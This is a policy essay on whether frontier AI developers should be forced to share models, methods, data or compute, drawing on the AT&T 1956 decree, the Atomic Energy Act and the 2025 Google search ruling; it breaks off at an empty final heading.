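# Remedies that force frontier AI developers to share, so that leads stay temporary

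## Why a lead in AI might not close by itself

A diffusion remedy is a rule that makes the leader in a technology share models, methods, data or computing power so that others can catch up. American law has required such sharing of telephone patents, pesticide test data and Google's search data. Similar rules could apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. The argument for such rules starts from the worry that a lead in AI might not close by itself. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. Most leads in technology end without legal intervention, but a developer whose AI can do AI research might keep its lead, because it could use its best model to build a better one before its rivals have matched the first.

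### How leads usually close

Engineers change employers and take what they know with them, and California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Researchers publish their methods. A 2017 paper from Google described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Competitors buy a product and take it apart, which US law allows even if they learn a trade secret (valuable information that the law protects for as long as it stays secret). Rivals also rediscover methods, which is much easier once someone has shown that a method works. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper describing its training.

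Something similar may have happened more slowly between two American labs. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether these were separate events. Perhaps both labs got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it reached Anthropic about a year later. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, as is supposed to happen under natural diffusion.

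Some of these channels are narrower for frontier AI than for a telephone or a drug. Customers mostly use models hosted on the provider's servers and never receive the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so rivals have no product to take apart. Rivals can still train their own models on a hosted model's answers (distillation), and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trail the leaders in cybersecurity by only six or seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing even the company's record of one training measure "took some consideration", since it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. And if AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer people will know the results, so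 rivals will learn less by hiring a leader's staff, and they won't be able to hire its AI systems.

### The feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, gives the fullest account of how this might happen and distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it.

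In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use computing time. The developer uses these to train a more capable model, which does the next round of research. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months, though improvements added after training take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips support better AI. This takes many months because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough chips to matter. Matching the existing stock might take a year. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and each factory takes years.

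A loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input. Twice the effort then yields software about 2.3 times as good, which supports more than twice the AI labour, so the next doubling comes sooner. But the estimate's range is 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 the loop fades. They put the chance that software alone sustains acceleration at roughly 50%, rising to 75% with chip technology and 90% with all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and conflict, which could stop any of the loops.

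The software loop matters most for diffusion remedies because a company can run it without outside help. Davidson and colleagues think it could concentrate power in one country or even one firm. Progress that depends on chips would spread power more widely, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all hold parts of the supply chain and could use them to bargain.

A leader's progress can feed on itself without lengthening its lead. Suppose two developers have equal compute (chips and data-centre capacity), and the speed of each one's research depends only on how good its own best model is. In symbols, capability *A* grows at a rate *f(A)*, with the same *f* for both. A follower that starts six months behind then reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, so the lead stays at six months, although the amount of progress made in six months grows. The lead lengthens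 only if the leader has some further advantage, such as compute bought with the profits of the better model, a refusal to sell that model to rivals, or the economies of scale that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries about.

### What six months is worth

If capability doubles every *T* months and a rival stays *d* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). A six-month delay is a gap of about 1.4 times (2^(6/12)) if capability doubles every 12 months, but 8 times (2^(6/2)) if it doubles every two months. A law that orders the leader to share after six months therefore limits the lead less as progress accelerates, even if the leader complies. The deadline would have to fall to one month to hold the gap at 1.4 times when capability doubles every two months.

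Measured doubling times have shortened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete, counted in the time a human would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated doubling time was seven months and is about three and a half for more recent models. At the older rate, a six-month delay would let the leader's models complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models could. At the newer rate, the tasks would be 3.3 times as long. A model that handles tasks three times as long isn't generally three times as powerful, so these figures show only that the gap under a fixed deadline widens, not by how much. Lawmakers could tie the deadline to capability instead of the calendar, but they would then need a measure of capability that both the leader and its rivals accept.

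### Evidence that research is speeding up

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's benchmark results, compute and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the findings, notes that the estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis and dropping to 1.4 when that analysis includes other labs' models.

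Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if compute keeps its old pace, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress scales with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the figure to around ten. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

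Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So the best available evidence on whether a leader is pulling away stays secret to protect the lead. A regulator deciding when a diffusion remedy should apply would face the same problem.

OpenAI has been more open, but its data are harder to interpret. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that a suitably transformed loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast.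 METR has since put the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly.

The kink in OpenAI's loss curve might show AI speeding up AI research, but ordinary human work, delayed and then released together, would produce the same bend. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model released around the kink delivered two years of research at once. Pretraining loss also misses a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's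 GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. General capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. The Anthropic assessment is therefore better evidence that AI is accelerating research, and the OpenAI curve adds only a little to it.

### Reasons to doubt a runaway lead

Limited compute could slow the software feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this loop in three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The second step is the weak one, since extra labour achieves little if researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled when its labour surged, even though its compute growth did not surge, which rules out the strictest version of this objection. A compute shortage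 could still slow progress later, and Davidson says that an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

A shortage of compute might not help the followers, because it would shift the advantage from whoever has the best ideas to whoever has the most chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A compute limit would therefore protect the US lead over China.

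Diminishing returns are another possible brake, and current estimates may understate them because many algorithms help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10% on a small training run and makes a huge run four times as efficient. A company that discovers it and then scales up will credit the whole fourfold gain to research. During a software explosion, compute would stay nearly fixed, so most of that gain would never appear. Davidson accepts the logic but guesses that the distortion is small, because companies probably compare models trained only a short time apart. The companies have the data needed to check this.

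Models also remain weak at research tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as choosing what to work on next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The leader's rivals also have AI researchers of their own. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's index, with Google close behind. If all three speed up together, none will pull ahead of the others. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are counted. Public rankings leave those models out, so a tie among released models is weaker evidence than it seems that the labs themselves are tied.

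These doubts make a runaway lead far from certain, but they give much less reason to think fixed sharing deadlines would work. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that. At three times the pace, a 12-month doubling time becomes four months, and a six-month delay becomes a 2.8-fold gap.

### What a leader could share

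A diffusion remedy aims for contestability, which means that a rival could in practice displace the current leader. A field can have the same leader for a decade and still be contestable, if the leader has to keep improving to stay there. Having many sellers doesn't make a field contestable if they all rent the leader's model and the leader can cut them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, recommends that access to frontier AI stay "available to many parties, both within and across countries". That is a weaker goal, since a customer with access can use the best model without being able to replace it.

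How far a remedy goes beyond access depends on what changes hands:

- **Use of the model.** Rivals send requests to a model on the leader's servers. The leader can monitor what they do and can end the arrangement.
- **Weights.** Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it, and no one can reliably recall the copy.
- **Methods.** Training recipes and algorithms let a rival build its own model if it has the compute. Much of this is trade secret and know-how, so permission to use it is worth little until someone writes it down and explains it.
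- **Data.** This covers training material, and also the records of use that accumulate with whoever has the most customers.
- **Compute.** A chip can do only one job at a time, so here the leader loses the use of what it hands over.

A sharing rule must specify who receives the work, how soon, and who pays for it, as well as what is shared. The choice of recipient matters because giving three vetted competitors a model that can find holes in software is very different from releasing it to the entire internet. Epoch's researchers got an open-weight model to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A deadline for sharing may lose its meaning if the doubling time halves, and it also matters whether anyone can withdraw what was shared if it proves dangerous. A developer that expects to hand over its work for nothing has less reason to invest in the next model,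 while a high enough fee keeps out the rivals that the rule was meant to help. The rule also needs an enforcer. METR's team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models even though Anthropic had invited it in. An agency that arrived uninvited would first have to find out which models exist.

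## The AT&T decree of 1956 and what compulsory patent licences did to innovation

Governments have made technology leaders share before, usually through compulsory licences. These let others use protected technology without the owner's consent, generally for a fee. One of the biggest such orders in American history settled an antitrust suit against AT&T, the telephone monopoly, in 1956. Economists have since measured how other inventors used the licensed patents.

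### What the decree ordered

AT&T controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research from its laboratory, Bell Labs. The group was known as the Bell System. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. It also wanted Bell to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

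Bell got off much more lightly than that. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, recount how the Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The attorney general then asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 Bell offered to license its patents. Investors seem to have welcomed the settlement talks in early 1954, when AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies.

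The consent decree (a settlement that a court enters as a binding order) followed on 24 January 1956. Bell had to license every patent it already held, free of charge, to anyone who asked except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing deals with Bell. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for patents issued after the decree. The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

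Bell also had to share some unpublished know-how. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981), a later ruling on what the decree meant, describes a duty to give licensees manufacturing drawings and specifications for a reasonable charge. Only US-based licensees free of foreign control qualified, and federal agencies could restrict the sharing for national security reasons. If the parties couldn't agree on a price, the court set one.

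The decree left the structure of the telephone business alone. AT&T kept Western Electric, and Western Electric kept its guaranteed customers.

### The effect on later inventions

Watzinger and colleagues used citations to measure how much other inventors built on Bell's work, since a new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on even when they are free to license. They took Bell patents published before the lawsuit, so the suit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 patents from other owners with the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations. Other companies cited the two groups equally often from 1949 to 1954, but cited Bell's patents more from 1955, when companies could have known that a settlement was coming.

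Without the decree, by this comparison, a Bell patent would have drawn about 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. The decree added 0.020 a year, an increase of 17%, or roughly 940 extra citations across all 7,820 patents over the period. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional inventions at up to $5.8 billion, which is an upper limit because the method assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

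Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1–6% of the sales price, with discounts for companies that could offer patents in return, and small firms had few to offer. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, whose access to Bell's patents did not change, didn't cite Bell's patents any more than before. A coincidental boom in Bell's fields in 1955 is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

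The threat of a compulsory licensing order had an effect before the order came. While the suit was pending, Bell's managers licensed the transistor to anyone on standard terms, because they did not want high charges to draw attention to the company's power. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course that included a factory visit. Thirty of the companies then paid $25,000 each in advance royalties. Citations to the transistor patents rose above those to similar patents in 1953 and averaged 52% more than expected. They did not jump again when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. Few patents are comparable to the transistor's, and Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the size of this effect at face value. But the timing suggests that open licensing and the course mattered more than the price.

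### Why telephones were different

About 42% of Bell's patents were most likely to be used in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the suit. Follow-on invention did not increase there. Almost all the extra citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), reports the same split.

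Watzinger and colleagues argue that the licences did not increase innovation in telephones because Bell controlled the customers. A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's patents, but Bell's operating companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market to sell in. Their explanation assumes that the licences would otherwise have had similar effects in every industry. They checked whether there was simply little left to invent in telephone technology, and found no sign of it.

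The decree therefore spread Bell's technology without making it easier for rivals to challenge Bell. The government sued again in 1974 with much the same complaint, and that suit led to the company's breakup. An equivalent order for AI might greatly help robotics firms and drug companies but leave the leading developer as hard to displace as before.

The parallel with AI is limited, because no AI developer controls its customers as Bell did. A company can switch model providers in an afternoon. Access to compute is scarcer than access to customers. If a rival receives the leader's weights but has a tenth of its chips, it can run only about a tenth as many AI systems doing research, and the leader will soon pull ahead again. A licence alone looks more promising among developers with similar amounts of compute.

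### Whether the owners cut their research

Bell kept inventing after the decree. Its later patents cited its earlier ones a little less often, but this drop was much smaller than the rise in citations by others. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell also shifted its research towards communications, the only business still open to it.

Bell's response to the decree is weak evidence about how forced sharing would affect investment in AI, because Bell was an unusual company. Regulators set its prices so that it earned a given return on its capital, which left it little reason to economise on research. The free licences also didn't reduce its sales in other industries, because it had none and the decree barred it from entering them. A frontier developer spends its investors' money, has no guaranteed return, and would be sharing with direct competitors. Watzinger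 and colleagues also say they can't tell how much patents motivate the companies that own them.

The other large natural experiment began in 1918, during the First World War, when the United States opened enemy-owned patents to American firms. It confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them, mostly between 1919 and 1922, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. The licences were non-exclusive and carried a royalty. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields by their exposure to licensing, and found that licensing raised invention by Americans by 20%. The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license, and may have picked the fields where they already expected to do well.

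Follow-up research examined the German firms whose patents the United States had licensed. According to a Hoover Institution summary, these firms went on to patent more in the affected fields, and more firms became active there. The estimated increases are 25% and 30%, depending on the method. The second estimate counts all German-owned patents as exposed, whether or not anyone licensed them, which avoids the bias from licensees choosing the most promising patents. The researchers think competition spurred the German firms on. That may be right, but the patents were seized because of a world war, and a German chemist in 1925 had no particular reason to expect another war to lead to the seizure of his next invention, so the study can't show how firms behave when they know in advance that they will have to share.

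American antitrust decrees come closer to that situation, since many of them bound companies for years. In *The economic effects of compulsory patent licensing* (1977), the economist F. M. Scherer compared companies under such decrees with others and found no sign that those under decrees did less research. But the government mostly sues large, technically strong companies, which might have spent heavily on research anyway.

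Owners may also have taken compulsory licences so calmly because they did not depend much on patents. *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2006) cites studies which found that patents played a surprisingly small part in established companies' decisions to invest in research. Such companies can also rely on secrecy and on being first. If those advantages mattered more to them, losing exclusive patent rights did them little harm. An AI diffusion remedy would take away both secrecy and the lead, so the mild response to patent licensing is a poor guide to how AI developers would respond.

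### The reserve power in the Atomic Energy Act

The AT&T decree depended on a lawsuit and came seven years after the complaint. Congress tried a faster approach for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies, and its section 153 provided for compulsory licences from the start, without proof of an antitrust violation. Only a few companies had nuclear experience, much of it gained at public expense. President Eisenhower wanted to keep them from building a patent monopoly before others could enter, and hoped that five years of compulsory licensing would be enough.

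The text, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets a demanding test. A company doing authorised nuclear work could ask the Atomic Energy Commission for a licence to someone else's patent, and the Commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days. It then had to find four things:

- the invention was of "primary importance" to atomic energy
- the licence was of primary importance to the applicant's work
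- that work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act
- the applicant could not get reasonable terms from the owner.

If the Commission granted the licence, the owner received a reasonable royalty but could not ask a court to stop the licensee. The licensee could start before anyone had settled the price, which was sensible because the board that handled royalty and compensation claims took a median of three years and four months per case.

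The Commission rarely, if ever, used the power. According to *Incentives & Awards*, a mid-1970s compilation from the federal energy research agency, officials told Congress in 1959 and 1964 that they had never used it. No company had applied by 1959, though at least two, Picker Corporation and Hewlett-Packard, had by the time of the compilation. Congress still extended the clause four times, and it now covers only patents applied for before September 1979.

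Officials called the Commission's power to force licensing a "reserve power" and argued that its existence might prevent abuse. Owners may have licensed more readily because they knew the Commission could force them to, but nobody can check this from the absence of cases. A simpler explanation is that private patents weren't much of an obstacle. The government owned most inventions that came out of its nuclear contracts, and by 1964 the Commission held about 3,300 patents, which it licensed free of charge to American companies. It had issued more than a thousand licences, mostly to small firms. Even so, a commissioner conceded that year that only about two of the seven equipment makers were doing really well. Private investors pay for most frontier AI research, so there is no comparable stock of public inventions, and access would depend much more on a reserve power.

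The Act also excluded dangerous knowledge from what had to be shared. It allowed no patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons and kept weapons information secret, so a company could obtain rights to a reactor fuel element without gaining access to a bomb design. Lawmakers could try to draw a similar line for AI, but they would struggle to separate a single model's civilian uses from its dangerous ones, because the same weights that help a bank find holes in its own software will also help a criminal find them. A regulator could instead license a weaker version or limit who receives the full one.

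### Secrets have to change hands

A patent owner publishes the invention in return for the right to exclude others. Engineers could already read the main transistor patents by 1951, so a licence only had to lift the legal bar on using them. AI developers keep weights and training methods as trade secrets. Cancelling a developer's legal rights in them would not give rivals the files, so an effective order has to force the developer to hand them over.

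American courts have ordered antitrust defendants to share industrial know-how. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring defendants to give licensees written information on their methods and processes for three years, at a reasonable charge. A 1953 order by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *United States v. General Electric Co*, covered blueprints and technical information on making lamps. Know-how seems to have mattered in the AT&T case too. Foreign companies could use Bell's patents free of charge but got no technical help, and Watzinger and colleagues found a smaller effect on their citations than on those of American companies.

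Congress has been more hesitant than the courts. The Senate's version of the 1970 Clean Air Act would have made companies license trade secrets and know-how, including manuals and blueprints, to others that needed them to meet pollution limits, though the licence could restrict further disclosure. One objection during the debate was that making all industries disclose everything they knew would be unworkable. The final law covered only patents. A court could order a licence and set its terms only after the attorney general certified that a company needed the invention to comply and that withholding it threatened competition. A statute forcing AI developers to hand over secrets would go further than Congress went in 1970.

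Model weights are in one respect easier to share than the know-how of the 1950s, because they are a finished product that a rival with enough chips can run on the day they arrive. An inspector can also test whether the delivered copy performs as well as the leader's own. Training methods are harder to share, because a written recipe may leave out what the staff know from experience, and the regulator can't easily tell what is missing. Bell ran its nine-day course voluntarily, and a court seems unlikely to order researchers to teach well.

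Sharing model weights by mistake is also harder to undo than licensing a patent by mistake. If a company loses its patent licence, a court can order it to stop making the product, and a factory is difficult to hide. A court can also order a company to delete weights, but it can't be sure that no copy remains. The 1956 decree offered free patent licences to nearly every applicant. The decree's narrower rules on technical information would be a better starting point for a model with dangerous capabilities, because they limited who could receive the information and let security agencies object.

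### Past inventions and future ones

The AT&T decree required Bell to license its existing patents for free and its new ones for royalties, which turned out to be close to what it had charged before. The free licences couldn't discourage the spending that produced the existing inventions, because Bell had already spent the money. A rule that also covers future inventions reduces what a company can expect to earn from the next one. Bell's research stayed steady after the decree, but this shows very little about what a company would do if it had to give away each new invention.

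Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $100 million a month for 18 months, or $1.8 billion in all, if the developer kept it to itself. If a standing rule makes the developer share after six months, and competition cuts its earnings to $30 million a month for the remaining 12, the total falls to $960 million, and the developer would do better not to build the model. Licence fees of $40 million would let it break even. If the government instead ordered sharing without warning six months after release, the developer would lose just as much money, but the model would already exist. This would work only once, because developers would then plan for another order.

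A standing rule of compulsory licensing may encourage enough research to offset what it discourages. Watzinger and colleagues describe a model by the economists Acemoglu and Akcigit in which every present and future patent is open to paid compulsory licensing. Leaders lose their profits sooner, which discourages research, but more firms are close enough to compete for the lead, which encourages it. Outside telephones, the AT&T decree had only the second effect. In AI, a standing rule would have both effects, and none of the studies shows which would be larger.

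A one-off order would also lose its effect sooner in AI. The patents that Bell had to license had an average of seven and a half years left to run, but if AI capability doubles every two months, a shared model would fall behind the newest one by a factor of 64 within a year. A single transfer could still have a lasting effect if AI systems do most of the research, because a rival with the same compute would then keep pace with the leader. If the leader has more compute or keeps some research methods to itself, it will pull ahead again and the government will have to repeat the order.

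Some antitrust orders did cover future inventions. Shaw's *Final Judgment*, a consent judgment against makers of electrical resistance products, required the companies to license patents they obtained over the next five years and to provide technical help with them. With a limited term, a company knows how long it must share, but it can delay finishing its best work until the term ends.

Bell seems to have done something similar with its own cut-off date. From the first half of 1955, when the company would have known roughly what the decree would contain, its pending applications began to take longer than other companies' to become patents. Any patent issued after the decree could earn royalties. Watzinger and colleagues could detect the delay decades later because the patent office records when each application arrives and when the patent is issued, but no public office keeps such records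 for training runs.

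## The Google search ruling and forced data sharing with AI rivals

American courts still order technology leaders to share. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google must give competitors some of the data behind its search engine. AI companies such as OpenAI can apply for it. The order doesn't require Google to share its AI models, but it had to settle many of the details that any diffusion remedy needs, such as who receives the data, what they pay and who checks compliance.

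### The violation, and how AI entered the case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. For more than a decade it had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make Google the default search engine. This brought Google more queries, and it used data on which results people clicked to improve its search results. Better results attracted more users and more advertising money, some of which funded more default deals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes Mehta's finding that this cycle let Google "persistently widen the data moat".

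An antitrust court may take away what a company gained by breaking the law. Google had gained data, so Mehta ordered it to share that data. This limits the precedent, because a court must tie a more drastic order more closely to the violation. A developer that gets ahead in AI through better research has broken no antitrust law. A court could give it an order like this one only if its refusal to give rivals access was itself illegal, which depends on separate legal tests.

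According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in September, no witness at the first trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. Mehta then designed the remedies partly to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI. Google objected that the trial had never examined AI products. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued in December, Mehta replied that a court can forbid conduct of the same type as the violation, and that chatbots increasingly do what search engines do. He limited the AI coverage to products that mainly answer questions across a wide range of topics, which excludes the AI features in Google Photos and Gmail.

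### What Google must hand over

The first set of data describes Google's web index, its database of pages found by crawling the web. For each page, a recipient gets the address, a note of any duplicates, the times Google first saw and last crawled it, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. Recipients don't get Google's copies of the pages, so they still have to crawl the pages themselves. Mehta limited the data to a single snapshot, to protect Google's and its competitors' incentives to innovate.

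The second set is the record of users' searches and clicks behind GLUE and RankEmbed, two systems that help Google choose and rank results. Google must release this record at least twice, and the court will decide on any further releases. The final judgment of 5 December 2025 exempts Google's algorithms, its ranking signals and its finished language models.

Recipients pay only the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of supplying them. They contribute nothing to Google's earlier investment, which PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* describes as more than two decades of work and billions of dollars. As with Bell's free patent licences, the owner had already spent this money. But this judgment lasts six years, so it may cover user data that doesn't exist yet, and Google will collect that data knowing it may have to share it.

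Google must also sell its search results to competitors while they build their own engines. Under a five-year licence, a competitor sends a query and immediately receives Google's ranked results, along with content such as maps and images. The price and other terms must be at least as good as those Google gives its existing customers. A competitor may send Google up to 40% of its US queries in the first year, and that limit then falls to push the competitor towards independence. A separate five-year licence covers text ads.

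Google has to answer queries only if they come from human users in the United States, a limit that may matter more to AI companies than the 40% cap. The judgment excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. AI assistants often turn one question into several searches of their own, and Google could argue that it doesn't have to answer those.

### Who qualifies, and who checks

A "qualified competitor" must offer, or plan to offer, a search engine, search ads or a general question-answering AI product in the United States. It needs a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the search or search-ad markets. Because competing "with" those markets is enough, a chatbot company can qualify without building a conventional search engine. A competitor must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies,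 after consulting a technical committee.

Certification lasts a year. The plaintiffs objected to yearly renewal as red tape, but Mehta agreed with Google that without it, a company could drop its plans to compete and still keep the data, and that an audit might catch this too late. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew easily. An order that helps companies catch up in one market can also strengthen a company that is ahead in another. OpenAI, for example, is new to search but is a leader in AI.

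Recipients may not resell the data, and may use it only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. Before Google releases any user data, the plaintiffs choose privacy safeguards, which Google then has up to six months to build. Removing names isn't enough, because people can be identified from their searches. After AOL published search logs without names in 2006, reporters identified a woman from her queries. The safest approach is to delete rare queries, but a small search engine needs those most.

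The technical committee has five members. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one, and those three choose the other two. Members may interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and read its source code, all at Google's expense. They can't work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterward. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) credits a similar body with much of the success of the Microsoft antitrust remedies two decades ago. For AI, the committee may be the most useful part of the order, because its access is backed by a court, whereas METR's reviewers at Anthropic saw what the company agreed to show them.

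### What the court refused

Mehta rejected the measures that would have hurt Google most. The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps later the Android operating system, but he found that Google hadn't used either to impose its illegal deals. He also refused to require the sharing of ads data, screens that ask users to pick a search engine, or the reporting of investments.

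Google may also keep paying to be the default, as long as the deals expire after a year and aren't exclusive. Similar limits apply to Gemini, its AI assistant. Mehta feared that a ban on payments would badly hurt the browser developers and phone makers that depend on them, and he thought AI companies had enough money to bid for default placement too. He conceded that the payments could weaken his other remedies, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

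This could repeat the weakness of the AT&T decree, which let rivals build telephones but left Bell in control of the customers. A rival with Google's data still has to get people to try its search engine. Fiona Scott Morton, Amelia Fletcher and other scholars have therefore proposed a compromise to the appeals court. Their rule, described in MLex's *Economists, scholars propose 'pay for half' remedy* (2026), would let Google buy default placement on only a fraction of devices.

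### Whether data keeps rivals out

Some economists doubt that data is much of a barrier to entry. Google's use of a record doesn't stop a rival from collecting similar ones, and each extra record adds less than the one before. Suppose 30% of people who type a certain query click on a certain result, and a search engine estimates this share from its logs. The typical error is 0.14 percentage points with 100,000 searches and 0.46 with 10,000, so for a common query, an engine a tenth of Google's size is barely worse off. Better algorithms can also substitute for data. Google trained RankEmbed on about a hundredth of the data its earlier ranking models used, and got better results. OpenAI made ChatGPT a success without Google's logs.

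In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested the argument by using Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing would improve with more data. They concluded that access to Google's clicks and queries might have only limited effects on market shares. Getting people to try Bing seemed to matter more. When the researchers paid Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep using it.

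The reply is that these averages hide rare queries. If Google has seen a query 50 times and a rival has seen it five times, the same calculation gives errors of about 6 and 20 percentage points, and the rival is close to guessing. Mehta found that even a small amount of data can noticeably improve a small search engine. The Department of Justice also quotes Google's chief scientist: "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data." This remark isn't a measurement, but Google had little reason to play down its algorithms. OpenAI asked for access to Google's search results in 2024, and Google declined. Chatbots look up current facts through a search engine, so a company's success with a chatbot doesn't show that it can do without search.

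Both sides may be right, but about different rivals. Bing already handles many queries and would gain little from more data. A new search engine would gain much more, but few users would see its better results. The AI equivalent of search data would be records of how people use the models. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on capability although ChatGPT had far more users, which suggests that such records aren't yet decisive. They would also be harder to share safely, since people reveal more to chatbots than to search engines.

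### The appeal and the slow start

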